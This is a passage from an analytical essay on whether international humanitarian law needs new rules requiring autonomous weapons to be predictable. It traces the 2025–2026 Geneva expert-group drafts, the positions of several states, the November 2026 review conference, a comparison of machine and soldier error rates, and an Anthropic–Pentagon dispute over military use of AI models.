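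The United States replied that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such norm. It proposed saying instead that states should test a weapon's reliability so that people can understand its capabilities and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with the rules on attack.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because the rules on attack concern what happens in a particular attack. Suppose testers know only that a weapon mistakes between 0.5% and 30% of civilian vehicles for launchers. In an area with 200 civilian vehicles, it would wrongly strike between one and 60 on average. With two civilian vehicles, the average would be between 0.01 and 0.6, and with none it would be zero whatever the rate. The weapon is equally unpredictable in all three areas, but in the third the commander can foresee that it will hit no civilian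 vehicle.

Existing law could therefore permit the use in the empty area, and it would almost certainly forbid the use among 200 vehicles. It implies that a commander must foresee the effects of each attack well enough to apply the rules. The commander can do this by knowing the system well, or by confining it to a place where its mistakes cannot harm anyone the law protects. Confinement also requires knowledge of the area, which must stay empty for as long as the weapon is active. Soldiers who surrender or lie wounded there are protected even if no civilian is nearby.

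### The ICRC's case for a prohibition

The ICRC bases part of its position on the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which it believes may cover some machine-learning systems. For example, if machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, the user may be unable to predict or explain its output. The user then lacks control over the weapon's effects, which may make it indiscriminate.

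The ICRC also wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use, and would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

A ban of this kind applies to the weapon rather than the attack, so the weapon in the example would probably be unlawful even in the empty area. Armed forces would therefore lose some uses that the present rules might allow. There are practical reasons to accept that loss, since a commander may be wrong about who is in the area, and a weapon bought for the desert may later be used in a town, perhaps by another army.

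The ICRC relies on precedent as well. States first restricted landmines and required precautions, and later banned anti-personnel mines. They banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely developed or used them. The ICRC fears that once armed forces routinely develop and use autonomous weapons, states will find the practice difficult to reverse.

The comparison with mines supports the ICRC on one point, since states prohibited anti-personnel mines because of whom they hit, even though everyone understands how a mine works. But people can learn to predict a machine-learning system better, whereas studying a mine does not make it less indiscriminate. A model that fails a predictability test in January might pass it in June, after trials in the right terrain. A treaty would need some way to decide when a system had become predictable enough, and the word "sufficiently" does not supply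 one. Vagueness alone is a weak objection, because IHL already uses open words such as "feasible" and "excessive". However, those words apply to attacks whose circumstances the commander can examine, while a ban on a weapon requires a judgement about every place where an army might use it, often years beforehand.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia has stated the opposing view most broadly. In September 2026, a week after the expert group finished its work, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The delegate said that human control was important, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript.

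The American position is narrower. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the United States opposed a single standard of human judgement and control on the grounds that states interpret such terms differently. The United States wanted the talks to set out in detail what IHL already requires, along with measures that help armies comply. In September 2026 it accepted the ideas of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, but opposed a new prohibition on conduct that existing rules already forbid.

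Türkiye objected mainly to the standard, arguing that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and that the draft could be read as demanding "a guarantee that cannot be given for any complex system". In a UN-transcribed statement on the last day of the talks, Türkiye said it understood references to control and human judgement to set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Israel said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with IHL.

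Some of these objections are easy to meet. Russia complained that nobody had explained what the terms meant, and offered to help define them. The next day, a delegate from Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability as the ability to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the British delegation said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning but are widely used technical terms. Türkiye proposed to meet its own objection by restoring a qualifier such as "adequately". Australia and Singapore supported a qualifier, and Pakistan, which cared most about the terms, agreed that absolute predictability was impossible.

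The claim that existing law suffices is partly true. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do to civilians already risks breaking the rules on attack. But if each state chooses its own forms of control, one army may require testing where the weapon will be used while another accepts the supplier's accuracy figure, and both can claim to comply. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

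A rule that weapons must be "adequately predictable" would not end this variation alone, since each state would decide what is adequate. More of the benefit would come from common measures attached to the rule, such as realistic testing and training for crews. The United States was willing to recommend testing, so the remaining disagreement with it was mostly about whether to name predictability as the quality the tests are meant to establish, and whether anyone could later treat a lack of predictability as a breach.

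States that use such weapons did not all oppose the wording on predictability and reliability. Ukraine, whose forces use machine vision widely on attack drones, supported keeping it. Its delegate argued that any responsible user would want both qualities and called the paragraph "ordinary common sense".

### How the Geneva text changed

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. Wording on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems was added and removed more than once. The United Nations disarmament office gives the dates of the main versions (UNODA, 2026).

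| Version | Wording on foresight |
|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | Included the predictability wording |
| 18 December 2025 | Dropped it, but banned use if a weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Kept that ban (paragraph 32) and restored all four terms (paragraph 39(c)) |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | Removed the qualifier "adequately" and asked for predictable effects as well as predictable operation |
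| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Restored "adequately" before "reliable", kept "predictable" and "traceable", and dropped explainability |
| Final report, September 2026 | Contains none of the four terms |

The December text of the GGE on LAWS omitted those terms but still covered much of what predictability means in practice. It called on states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of engagements. It also called on states to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing and training. However, a state could satisfy the text with limits on use alone, without showing that the system itself behaved consistently.

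The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the return of the four terms in 2026. In its August working paper, the ICRC explained why it considered them essential. Read together, paragraphs 32 and 39(c) put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so on this reading they mostly clarified the law. The paper listed separately the provisions that would go beyond existing IHL, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This weakens the objection that paragraph 39(c) created a new obligation, but it makes the American complaint about duplication somewhat more plausible.

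On the morning of 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed IHL language, while many others considered them very important. That afternoon, the United States said it would prefer to delete paragraph 39(c), and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru supported keeping its main ideas, and several offered to adjust the wording. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could take them up.

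The group worked by consensus, so a few states could block a text that most others accepted. On 4 September the chair proposed to "stop the clock" so that the meeting could run past its deadline, and the session ended early the next morning. Human Rights Watch found that the adopted report no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

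Some language on foresight remains. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report's measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances "can be understood". The December draft had called for states to ensure that these effects "are understood". On 3 September, he had explained that the wording changed because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The newer wording is weaker because, if a weapon's engineers know that it fails on wet ground, its limitations can be understood even if the crew that launches it in the rain does not know about them.

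The chair's summary and Human Rights Watch's account do not make clear whether the separate ban in paragraph 32 survived. The United States had called the ban unclear and duplicative. Human Rights Watch reports only that the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL.

Removing the terms did not change the law, because the report is not a treaty and deleting a phrase from it cannot cancel an existing obligation. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text neither creates new obligations nor alters existing ones. A state that defends the use of a poorly understood weapon may still cite the deletion as evidence that governments declined to make predictability a legal standard. Its opponents can answer that several of those governments considered the phrase redundant because the rules on attack already covered the point.

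### The November 2026 decision

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. On 21 November, the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference decides by consensus, and according to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons.

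The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

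Support for such rules has grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The second count uses a broader category, so the difference overstates the growth. The CCW decides by consensus, so this support is not enough to adopt rules there. The new mandate allows states to reintroduce the deleted terms. Because the legal form is still open, some governments may accept stronger wording than they would in a treaty, but they may also resist it for fear that the text will become a treaty.

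### If machines err less often than soldiers

Some governments see autonomous weapons as a way to protect civilians. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States argued that new technologies can help armies comply with IHL, and that using these opportunities can be as important as minimising risks. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it expects similar benefits. Suppose they are right, and that soldiers strike the wrong target in 4% of attacks and a machine in 2%. Over 1,000 attacks, the machine would make 20 fewer wrong strikes.

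On these figures, it is hard to reject the machine merely because nobody can predict which 20 of its attacks will go wrong, since the soldiers' 40 wrong attacks are equally unpredictable. Türkiye was right that no one can guarantee the behaviour of a system with human operators. The duty to take precautions also counts in the machine's favour, because it covers the choice of means and methods, and a commander who preferred soldiers only because their mistakes are more familiar would be accepting 20 additional wrong strikes.

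This argument relies on the 2% error rate, which is itself a prediction. If the machine moves from dry farmland to a flooded town, its error rate might be 1% or 15%. Soldiers would probably do worse in the flood too, but the machine's advantage might disappear without anyone knowing. Anyone who claims that a machine will err less often than soldiers is predicting its performance, at least on average, and they can't make that comparison if the system is unpredictable in the conditions of the attack.

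Foreseeable errors are also easier to prevent. Suppose that 30 of the soldiers' 40 errors occur in 200 attacks at the end of long shifts. A commander who knows this can cancel those attacks, which leaves 10 errors in 800. If the machine's errors follow no known pattern, cancelling any 200 of its attacks leaves about 16. The soldiers now make fewer errors than the machine, although they began with twice its error rate, but the army has given up a fifth of its attacks. With these cancellations, the soldiers do better only if the machine's error rate is above 1.25%. At a rate of 0.5%, the machine would make about four errors in 800 attacks, compared with the soldiers' 10.

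Soldiers and autonomous weapons also differ in law. The December 2025 draft stated that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander who sends a platoon into a village does not have to foresee every shot, because each soldier must judge the target and can answer for that judgement. When a commander activates an autonomous weapon, nobody else has to make that judgement before it strikes. In forecasting what the weapon will do, the commander must therefore make judgements that the members of a platoon would share. A supporter of autonomous weapons can reply that being able to prosecute a soldier afterwards does not make civilians safer.

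That reply is persuasive where an army has tested the machine thoroughly in conditions like those of the attack and found that it makes far fewer errors than the army's soldiers. Its remaining unpredictability is then a poor reason to accept more civilian deaths. Where the tests do not apply, nobody has compared the machine with soldiers in the relevant conditions, and its supporters are asking the commander to trust that it would make fewer errors.

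### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 contract dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon raised some of the same questions. Anthropic said that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's claim about reliability is empirical. Testers could in principle check it for a particular model, task and place, and it may stop being true as models improve. It would need to be more specific to settle a legal question, because a model might be too unreliable to pick out launchers in a town but reliable enough to recognise warships in an empty stretch of sea.

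The Pentagon's demand is about who decides whether a model is fit for such weapons. A government can accept that today's models are unfit and still hold that its own commanders and lawyers should make that judgement, since they answer for the attack and know the mission. A supplier can reply that it knows of weaknesses in its model that the buyer has not found, and that it may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Better test results would not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every error rate and still disagree about who should decide.

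If the rules on attack already require a commander to foresee a weapon's effects, then using a model too unreliable for the task is unlawful, and the Pentagon's formula of "all lawful uses" excludes it. The formula protects civilians only as well as the process that applies it, which for American autonomous weapons means the legal review and the tests under Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's refusal could not make a use unlawful, but a reasonable reviewer would consider a warning from the developer. After such a warning, it would be harder to argue that nobody could have expected the model to fail.
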